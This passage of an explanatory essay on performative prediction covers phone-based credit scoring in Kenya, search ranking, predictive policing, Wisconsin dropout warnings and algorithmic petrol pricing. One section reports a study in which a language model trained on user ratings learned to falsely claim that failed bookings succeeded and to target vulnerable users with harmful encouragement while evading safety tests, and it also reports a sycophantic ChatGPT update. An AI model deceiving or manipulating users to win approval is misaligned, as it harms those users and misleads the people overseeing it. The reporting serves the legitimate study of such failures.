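For the first few weeks, the app recorded how people normally used their phones. It then paid them to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts people sent was by far the easiest to change. It responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texts is imprecise.

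Björkegren and colleagues assume that a behaviour gets steadily harder to change the further a person moves from their usual level, x. If a rule pays β cents for each unit of the behaviour, the person chooses

x + β/c

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The estimated c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The standard rule for spotting high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made, because those weights best fitted the weeks without incentives. The formula predicts that a typical person who knows this rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) and make 1.3 more calls.

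These changes would do little harm if everyone made the same ones. Suppose two people each send 50 texts a week and a rule pays one cent per text. If both respond by sending 25 more, the policymaker can offset this by lowering every payment by 25 cents. But if one sends 10 more and the other 40 more, their payments end up 30 cents apart, although they differ only in how readily they game the rule. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

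The researchers therefore built a second rule that took gaming into account. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment a person should get and α is a fixed amount. A standard rule leaves out β/c and so assumes that nobody will react. In the language of the theory, the early weeks of the experiment estimated a distribution map, and the robust rule minimises performative risk on that map. For high earners, it cut the deduction per text from 0.395 cents to 0.107 and ignored incoming texts, which are also easy to change.

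In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to challenges that used one of the two kinds of rule. Some people learned only which characteristic the app was meant to predict, while others also saw the formula and an earnings calculator. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared difference between the payment under the rule and the correct payment), averaged over all the characteristics.

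| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on behaviour without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly more accurate on past behaviour, but once people knew the formulas, the robust rule's error was 11% lower (p = 0.021). A developer who chose between them on historical accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Both rules are algorithms, so the experiment didn't test whether human decision-makers would have done better. It does show, with real people and real money, that a lead on past data can reverse after deployment. The accuracy argument's second premise assumes this won't happen.

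Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead led to an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. Secrecy protected the rules fairly well, at least for a week at a time. Among people who didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. Among those who knew it, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

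Gaming did much less damage than the researchers' model of behaviour had predicted. The model implied that publishing the standard rules would raise the typical error from $3.66 to $7.78, but the actual rise was about a quarter as large. Perhaps following a formula with several parts takes more effort than sending extra texts for a fixed fee. The prediction was far too pessimistic even though it was based on measured reactions, so simulations that assume how people will react deserve at least as much caution. The model was much more accurate for the robust rules, predicting an error of $4.02 when the experiment found $4.13.

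The rules were poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, and the typical error of the published standard rule was larger than the average payment of $3.96. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen, whereas a real lender might use hundreds. The payments were similar in size to a typical digital loan, but participants kept the money while borrowers must repay loans, so the incentive to game the rules may have been stronger than it is for borrowers.

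Some of the robust rules were also slightly wrong, because the researchers had to use preliminary estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change, and because the rules before 21 January 2020 contained a calculation error. The researchers estimate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the best one.

A lender might prefer to ask experts how people will game a rule, since that is cheaper than an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff at the Nairobi centre that ran the study, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The costs of gaming the rule implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment, but they could still help in predicting income. According to the paper's 2026 online appendix, the standard rule for income would have a predicted error of $3.88 when published, compared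 with $3.64 for a rule that used the survey's costs and $3.59 for one that used the experiment's. For intelligence, using the survey's costs made almost no difference.

### Advice that learns from the people it advises

Björkegren and colleagues could check their rules against a survey, but many organisations don't have such a reliable record. A company usually trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, some of which are wrong. Once doctors start using the model, its advice affects their later diagnoses, and the company may train the next version on those. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) study where this process leads. The model's predictions change the record that the company treats as the truth, but they don't change the patient's disease, so this isn't performativity in the strict sense.

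Suppose a model's answers are worth 70% of the best possible answer, and people who see them reach 80%. If the next model copies those people perfectly, it also reaches 80%, and people may then improve on it again. Quality stops changing when people do no better or worse than the answers they see. It can also fall from one model to the next, if people do worse than the answers they see. The company can't tell whether quality is rising or falling, because it measures only how well the model matches people's decisions.

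If people accept all advice without checking it, any model is stable, however inaccurate. A model with 70% accuracy would lead to decisions with 70% accuracy, and the company would find that its experts agreed with the model every time.

Sühr and colleagues studied how people respond to a model's suggestions, using a puzzle with a known best answer. In a knapsack problem, a person is given a list of items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The researchers recruited 1,408 people in Britain and analysed results from 1,289, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Each person was given ten problems of 18 items, with three minutes for each problem. Some got no advice, and others got suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92% of the best possible value.

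People scored 90.9% with no advice, 89.4% with the worst model, and 92.6% with the best. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. People outscored the worst model itself by 17.5 percentage points and the best by about half a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that the process would settle at about 92%.

Within the range they tested, the quality of the first model affects how long this takes but not the final result. If the company started with the 72% model, people would produce answers that score about 89%, so a single retraining would fix most of the problem. But a company would more likely start by training on the answers of people without advice, who already score 90.9%. That company would gain only about one percentage point from the whole process.

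Higher pay made no detectable difference to scores. Participants earned £2 if they averaged at least 70%, and some also got a bonus of 2p, 10p or 20p for each percentage point above that. At the top rate, a person who scored 90% would have earned £6 instead of £2. Average scores ranged only from 88.6% to 90.0% across the pay rates, and the group with the largest bonus had the lowest. But the researchers varied pay only for people without advice, so they didn't test whether a bonus would make people use advice more carefully.

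People sometimes submitted their own answer when the model's was better, even though the screen showed the value of both. They rejected advice from better models less often, but those rejections were more likely to be mistakes. This resembles the bail judges whose overrides did worse than the risk score. If people had always submitted the better of the two answers, the process would have settled above 92%. A computer could enforce that for knapsack problems but not for medical diagnoses, because a doctor can't see the value of a diagnosis on a screen.

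The researchers measured people's response to each model once and did not run the full loop. To avoid several rounds of data collection, they trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers, and assumed that each new model would copy people perfectly. Models trained on people's answers might make different mistakes, which people might find harder to notice. The 92% figure also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers counted only perfect solutions, people were still improving on the best model, so the process had not settled anywhere in the range they tested.

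In this case, human review stopped a bad model from perpetuating itself but added almost nothing to a good one. This is probably because people could solve the puzzles well on their own and immediately see the value of an answer.

### How much a search engine can change clicks

A search engine can influence people just by changing the order of its results. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a way to measure such influence. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by any action available to it. The average effect of any single action is therefore a lower bound on the platform's performative power.

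The paper applies this idea to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Ads in the second position got clicks on about 2.3% of searches. Showing an ad in the first position instead raised this by 0.48 percentage points, or 21%.

An effect of this size can make a prediction look better than it is. Suppose a search engine has two equally appealing ads, predicts that one will attract more clicks, and puts it first. On these figures, 10,000 searches would bring that ad about 281 clicks and the other about 233. The prediction would seem correct, although the engine caused the difference by putting that ad first. This is a simple case of steering. A model retrained on those clicks would rate the first ad as more appealing unless its designers corrected for position.

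Narayanan and Kalyanam used existing records, so their estimate relies on separating the effect of an ad's position from the effect of whatever put it there. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have since studied online search with a randomised experiment, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss in their review. A browser extension randomly rearranged the search results on its users' screens and recorded how their clicks changed. The results in each position were therefore equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks must come from the position. The design also lets outsiders measure a platform's influence without its cooperation.

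However, clicks are a narrow measure of influence. A search engine that moves the most useful result to the top also changes many clicks, and its users benefit. Performative power measures how much a platform can change behaviour, but judging whether a change is harmful requires other evidence.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

A search company knows how it orders its results, but a model trained to get good reactions from people may learn ways to influence them that nobody at the company training it chose. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early experimental study of this problem.

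The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, it held conversations with simulated users, and another language model predicted how those users would rate its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially high or low ratings, and started the next round with the updated version. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

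In one setting, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. Both kinds of reply improved the ratings, though the bookings still failed.

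In another setting, simulated users asked the model whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This is also steering, because the model raised its ratings by changing users' behaviour, though the measure here is ratings rather than prediction error.

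The study's most worrying result came from conversations modelled on therapy, in which the researchers made only some users give good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely show in the model's average behaviour. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to see two with these users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰⁰).

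Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reliably detect the problem either. The manipulative models often scored about the same as before training, and some scored better. Williams and colleagues also let the models write out private reasoning before replying. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A person who relied on it to supervise the model could easily be misled.

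The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes left the models with subtler forms of manipulation.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote in their weaknesses by prompting another model to describe the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This probably made them easier to recognise than real people would be. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting about harmful choices was unrealistic. Real customers would also eventually find out that they had no flight, although perhaps after they had rated the conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that training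 on ratings can lead a model to exploit users' weaknesses where they exist, but it does not show how many real users have them.

It is also unclear how far results from a small 2024 model apply to the much more capable models that followed. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the manipulation results from flawed feedback and not from the particular method. But more capable models might also respond better to safety training, which this experiment could not test.

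OpenAI met a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

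Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company released the update based on the tests and the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

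The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to get good ratings. Their approval was unsurprising and couldn't show whether the ratings had rewarded the wrong thing. The expert testers, who judged the model in a different way, felt a vague unease that was right this time, but we can't tell from one failure how often testers have felt the same about updates that caused no trouble.

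### Reactions that take months or involve a whole market

Because Björkegren and colleagues assigned rules at random in the Kenyan experiment, they could attribute the extra errors to publishing the formula rather than to something like a holiday week when everyone made more calls. But participants had little time to learn, because their challenges could change every week. Nobody got a secret challenge after seeing a formula for the same characteristic, which made the comparison cleaner but prevented the kind of learning that a lender would have to worry about.

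A lender's rule may stay much the same for months, and borrowers can share what they learn about it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. In a week-long trial, that lender's secret rule would probably have looked safe.

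To help participants learn faster, the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour, then discussed these methods with every participant, according to the 2020 version of their paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They also used their estimates to simulate a lender that kept retraining the standard rule as people adapted. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than if the lender had never retrained it. A trial that stopped after four rounds would have missed this decline.

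Reactions across a whole market are harder to capture in an experiment. If one app in Nairobi rewards outgoing calls, only its users have a reason to make more of them. If every lender did so, someone could profit by selling software that places the calls, and a phone company might change its prices. The experiment measured how hard it is for people to change their calling behaviour under existing conditions, and both of these developments would alter that. Similarly, companies spend many millions of dollars a year trying to raise their websites' search rankings, but they have no reason to respond when a browser extension rearranges the results on one volunteer's screen.

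## Simulations, trials and records from policing and schools

Police forces and school authorities have used predictions across whole cities and states for years, long enough to produce reactions that a short experiment would miss. In policing, the predictions also affect the evidence used to judge them. A patrol records the offences it comes across in the district it visits, but offences it would have found elsewhere may never be recorded. This is another case of selective labels, because patrols change which crimes the police know about even if the number of crimes stays the same.

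### Patrols that follow their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for one district and black for another. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to that colour's district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

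Even when crime is equally common in both districts, the police may never find this out. If they happen to find a few more crimes in one district early on, they send more patrols there, and those patrols record more crime. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in either district is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%.

If crime rates differ, the allocation runs away. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 30% of the time in North and 20% of the time in South, so North should get 60% of the patrols. The police start with 50 records from each district and send out 100 patrols a round, divided in proportion to all the records so far. The average results are:

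| Round | Patrols (North / South) | Crimes found (North / South) | North's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 15 / 10 | 52.0% |
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 15.6 / 9.6 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 53.7 / 46.3 | 16.1 / 9.3 | 55.1% |
| 8 | 59.2 / 40.8 | 17.8 / 8.2 | 60.0% |

North's share then keeps rising and reaches 80% after about 140 rounds. It can't stop at 60%, because 60 patrols in North would find 18 crimes and 40 in South would find 8, so 69% of the new records would come from North. North's higher crime rate affects the records twice, because each patrol there finds more crimes and because more patrols go there.

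Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. With rates that close and 50 records from each district at the start, however, the higher-crime district's share would reach 80% only after more than 200 million records, on average. Systems that drop old records can concentrate patrols much faster, because recent patrols then supply more of the data.

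The researchers correct for this by discarding each record from patrols with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. When North gets 60% of the patrols, the police drop, on average, 60% of its 18 new records and 40% of South's 8. This leaves 7.2 from North and 4.8 from South, so North has the correct 60% of the remaining records. Survey researchers make a similar adjustment when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

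Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with figures on drug crime in Oakland, California, from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two areas with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there. The corrected urn settled near 56.7%.

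They got similar results with PredPol, a commercial system that adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so that each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. Its forecasts varied wildly between simulations until the researchers filtered the records. After that, the forecasts stayed around the correct share but were still noisy. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an apt explanation, that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere.

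The correction works only if patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still contain that bias. A department also has to know which records came from patrols and which came from the public.

Reports from the public greatly weaken the loop, since people can call the police from anywhere. If reports reflect true crime rates and carry half the weight, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. PredPol has said that it doesn't use arrests or drug offences to make its forecasts (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). The urn is therefore a better model of drug policing, where few victims call the police, than of burglary.

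### The Los Angeles trial

The most direct field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, where researchers tested an aftershock model between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. They were randomly assigned boxes chosen by either the algorithm or a crime analyst, and didn't know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used only the times and places of reported crimes.

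Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The table gives totals for the three divisions, with one division's figures scaled because it had fewer algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole of the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
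| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Arrests and crimes inside the boxes both nearly doubled on algorithm days, but total arrests hardly changed. Arrests per crime fell clearly in one division and stayed about the same in the other two. Brantingham and colleagues also found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. They could not test whether arrests were already biased under both maps, and they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

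The trial is also some of the best evidence for the accuracy argument's second premise, that the AI's advantage persists at scale. The algorithm's boxes contained about twice as many reported crimes as the analysts' boxes while officers were patrolling both, so its predictions were more accurate than human experts' after deployment as well as on old records. Some of those crimes may have been recorded only because a patrol was there, but that probably can't explain a gap this large, since the public reports most of the burglaries and similar crimes that police record.

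Support for the third premise, that predicting better means deciding better, is weaker. Patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, compared with 3.5% for those using the analysts' maps, but these estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime. Akpinar and colleagues describe two other trials, one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so the patrols themselves created few arrest records that could have contributed to a feedback loop.

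When a patrol prevents some of the predicted crimes, the forecast that prompted it becomes less accurate. A model retrained on the resulting records might then rate the area as safe, and the area might lose its patrols, much as patients in the earlier hospital example lost the treatment that had helped them.

The Los Angeles result doesn't show whether a feedback loop would develop over many years. The trial lasted between five and eight months in each division, and the algorithm used reports of property crime, the data least likely to cause a loop. The design would also have hidden some feedback. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions on different days, and presumably both used the divisions' crime reports. If a patrol on an algorithm day added a record, the analyst could have seen it the next morning, so any distortion would have affected both maps and partly cancelled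 out in the comparison. A test of long-run feedback would have to use the two methods in separate districts for years.

Akpinar and colleagues note that Brantingham and colleagues, who ran the arrest study, had ties to PredPol. Those ties are a reason to want an independent replication, but the study assigned days at random, which makes its short-run findings fairly hard to dismiss. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses arrests or discretionary offences as its data.

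### Uneven reporting and longer simulations

Crime reports from the public are also biased, because people in some places report a larger share of crimes than people in others. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 30% of them, while another has 80 and residents report 60%. The police see 30 burglaries in the first district and 48 in the second, so they send more patrols to the second, even though it has fewer burglaries.

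Akpinar and colleagues simulated this for Bogotá, using a survey in which about 10,000 residents of 19 districts said which crimes they had suffered and whether they had reported them. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more. The prediction model closely matched the process that generated the simulated crimes, so the researchers could attribute the errors mostly to differences in reporting. The simulation left out any effect of patrols, so the misallocation doesn't depend on a feedback loop.

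It is hard to predict which communities would be worse off. In the American research that Akpinar and colleagues review, people in poorer neighbourhoods were not consistently less likely to report crime, and assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate in one study. The police also have to accept a report before it becomes a record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents.

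Patrols could also change how willing people are to report crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policy in Bolivia, assumes without testing that people report more crime when they trust institutions, so a reform can add police records without any increase in crime. Public reports would strengthen the loop in the urn model if patrols build trust, but would partly offset it if patrols damage trust, because reports would then fall in the most heavily patrolled places. Counting only public reports may therefore not fully protect a system from its own effects.

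Comparing PredPol with older methods is more useful for the accuracy argument than showing that it is biased. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes have clustered. They used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, and varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, and each system learned from what its own patrols had found.

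Both methods concentrated patrols more over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings, but its lead tended to shrink. It did best in four settings on the first day, but by the last day a hot-spot map based on a year of records did best in six. A short trial would therefore have been too favourable to PredPol in some settings.

PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police presence in five of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that its bias grew faster than that of hot-spot maps and could become worse in the long run. On one measure of racial bias, however, a hot-spot map based on a month of records changed fastest in most settings. In some cases the bias was towards over-policing white neighbourhoods. These results depend on simplifying assumptions, including that crime is reported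 at the same rate everywhere and that patrols don't affect crime.

The simulation had no human analysts, but officers can create the same feedback loop without software by returning to the streets where they made arrests last month. The loop is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer people to AI. A department that replaced its algorithm with a hot-spot map or officers' memories could lose some accuracy and still have the feedback loop.

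### Accurate dropout warnings in Wisconsin

When a school is warned that a student may drop out, the warning is meant to change the outcome by leading someone to help, which should make the student more likely to graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of such warnings. Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, race and family income. School counsellors mainly used the labels it gave students to decide which new high-school students to help first.

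The labels predicted on-time graduation. Among about 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk.

These figures don't show whether the label helped, because high-risk students would have graduated less often anyway. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. Students generally got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. A student at 75.4% and one at 75.6% are nearly the same on average, but only the first got the label. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

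They estimated that labelling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to nearly 12 points, so the label may have helped a lot, done nothing or even done slight harm. About 11% of Wisconsin's 65,000 students per grade got the label, and a 4.8-point gain for all of them would mean roughly 340 more graduates a year. But the estimate is based on only 1,888 students near the cut-off, and students at much higher risk could respond differently.

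Perdomo and colleagues call a successful high-risk label a "self-negating prophecy". Help that works makes the prediction less accurate, as when a medical warning prevents the event it predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 70 of 100 students will graduate if nobody intervenes. If a school ignores the prediction, 70 will graduate, so among schools with such a model, accuracy after deployment would be highest where staff helped nobody.

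A school may have helped its students even if the model's accuracy stayed stable. The help may have reached only a few students, or the model may have been trained on data from earlier students who got the same help, in which case a prediction of 70% would already include the benefit.

The Wisconsin system looked less accurate in use than its developer had expected, with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.86, and it consistently underestimated graduation. White students with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 35%, and non-white students with the same rate had scores closer to 60%. Help prompted by a label could not explain such large gaps, even if it raised graduation rates by five or twelve points. A rough calculation from the three labels also suggests that a five-point gain among high-risk students would lower the AUC by only about 0.02. Most of the decline probably had other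 causes, such as changes in the student population or flaws in the original model.

Because of the underestimates, a school that worked down the list from the lowest score would also have reached white students before non-white students with the same actual risk.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on data about students and schools, and another on school and district data alone. Of the 11% of students the first model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% rated most at risk by the second. The first model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that schools would have raised the graduation rate just as much by using the second to decide whom to help.

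This assumes that help raises the chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points for every student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. The study couldn't reliably measure any benefit, so it can't show whether students at 61% respond as well as students at 68%. The students chosen using the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. That model would also miss struggling students in successful schools.

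Even so, the argument is a good reason to doubt that more accurate predictions must lead to better decisions. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and the state could find those schools without scoring individual students. Its harder problem was knowing what would help the students there. The study didn't compare the system with counsellors' judgement, so it doesn't show that counsellors would have identified students better.

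### A trial in 73 schools

A randomised trial isn't limited to students near a cut-off. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 37 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using an early-warning system in the 2014–15 school year, while 36 others continued as before. The trial included 37,671 students in their first or second year.

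After one year, 10% of students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the others, and 21% had failed at least one course, compared with 26%. Suspensions were the same in both groups, and so was the share of students with too few credits to graduate on time (14%). Perdomo and colleagues also say that a two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions, but their account of the first trial leaves out the difference in course failures.

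The improvements are encouraging, but their cause isn't clear. Most schools carried out little of the planned programme, and those with the system did not report offering students more kinds of help than other schools did. But they were more likely to have a team responsible for students at risk, which may have been enough to get some of those students back into class.

The trial ended too early to measure graduation. Absence and course failure predict dropping out, but researchers established that link mostly in schools that weren't using these warnings to try to reduce absence and failure. A phone call home might get a student to class without solving whatever was making her likely to drop out. If so, her attendance would improve more than her chance of graduating, and a model trained on older records would overestimate that chance.

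### The withdrawal of Wisconsin's system

Wisconsin no longer gives schools these predictions. In April 2023, The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* drew attention to the system's use of race and income. That September, García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, described students who found the labels stigmatising and staff who lacked proper training to respond to them. A label that embarrasses a student without bringing help could make graduation less likely, and the confidence interval in the Wisconsin study does not rule out a small effect of this kind.

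The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter, it told district administrators that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students, and that schools should keep using local data to prevent dropouts. The department did not mention accuracy or the estimated effect on graduation in the letter.

On-time graduation has since reached a record high in 2024–25, according to *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, 2026). This doesn't show that schools do better without the warnings, because most of those graduates started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still see the scores. The first class to start high school after the withdrawal entered in 2024 and is due to graduate in 2028. Researchers could then compare how graduation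 rates changed in districts that had regularly looked at the scores and in the roughly one-third that had not.

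## Observations of markets after algorithms were adopted

Researchers can observe how a whole market reacts to pricing software in Germany, where every petrol station has had to report each price change to a government office as it happens since August 2013. Drivers can see the prices on websites, apps and car navigation systems, and competing stations can see them too. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened to profit margins where stations started using it.

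### Petrol prices in Germany

The software sets prices using data on costs, past sales and competitors' prices, and updates its rules as new sales come in. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's co-authors, the developers say most customers let the software run without human intervention. Many of these firms may therefore have already removed people from pricing decisions.

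Price records don't show which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

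Comparing adopters' margins before and after adoption isn't enough to show that the software changed them, because the reason for adopting could also affect margins. An ambitious new manager, for example, might buy the software and also decide to charge more. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes adoption more likely but shouldn't affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by training staff or subsidising new technology, and it is unlikely to do so because one station has a new manager.

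By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode had no measurable increase. In postcodes with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted, but didn't rise where only some adopted.

The size of the increase in margins is uncertain. For postcodes where both of two stations adopted, a working paper by Assad and colleagues put it at 28%, and a later version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) put it at 38%. The later version used a different method of identifying adopters and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, up from 20%. MSI's announcement of a talk by Ershov (2024) gives 30% for markets of two or three stations. The effect on drivers is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the 38% rise in margins came to 3.2 cents a litre when petrol cost about €1.36.

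The likely explanation is that the software makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €800. If one cuts its price by a cent and the other takes all day to respond, the first might sell 13,000 litres at a margin of 7 cents and earn €910. If the competitor's software matches the cut within minutes, the first station still sells about 10,000 litres and earns €700, less than if it had left its price alone. The stations don't have to agree to anything or even contact each other. Clark and Ershov note that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries.

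The price records fit this explanation. Where both stations in a postcode had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which is plausible if the software had to learn from experience that undercutting was unprofitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which simple programs learned only from their own past profits. They still reached prices above the competitive level, and punished price cuts before returning to the high price.

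Stations that were alone in their postcode didn't gain from the software, and in the 2021 version of the paper their highest prices fell. If the software raised earnings elsewhere by forecasting demand better, these stations should have gained too.

A change of strategy at headquarters is harder to rule out. A brand might have bought the software as part of a wider plan to compete less on price, and the estimate based on the instrument would then include the effects of the whole plan. The year's delay counts somewhat against this, since a company that wanted higher margins could have raised its prices straight away. The researchers also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the shared supplier could have coordinated their prices directly, without separate programs having to learn to avoid undercutting each other.

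Prices can rise without every competitor adopting pricing algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2023 study by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology.

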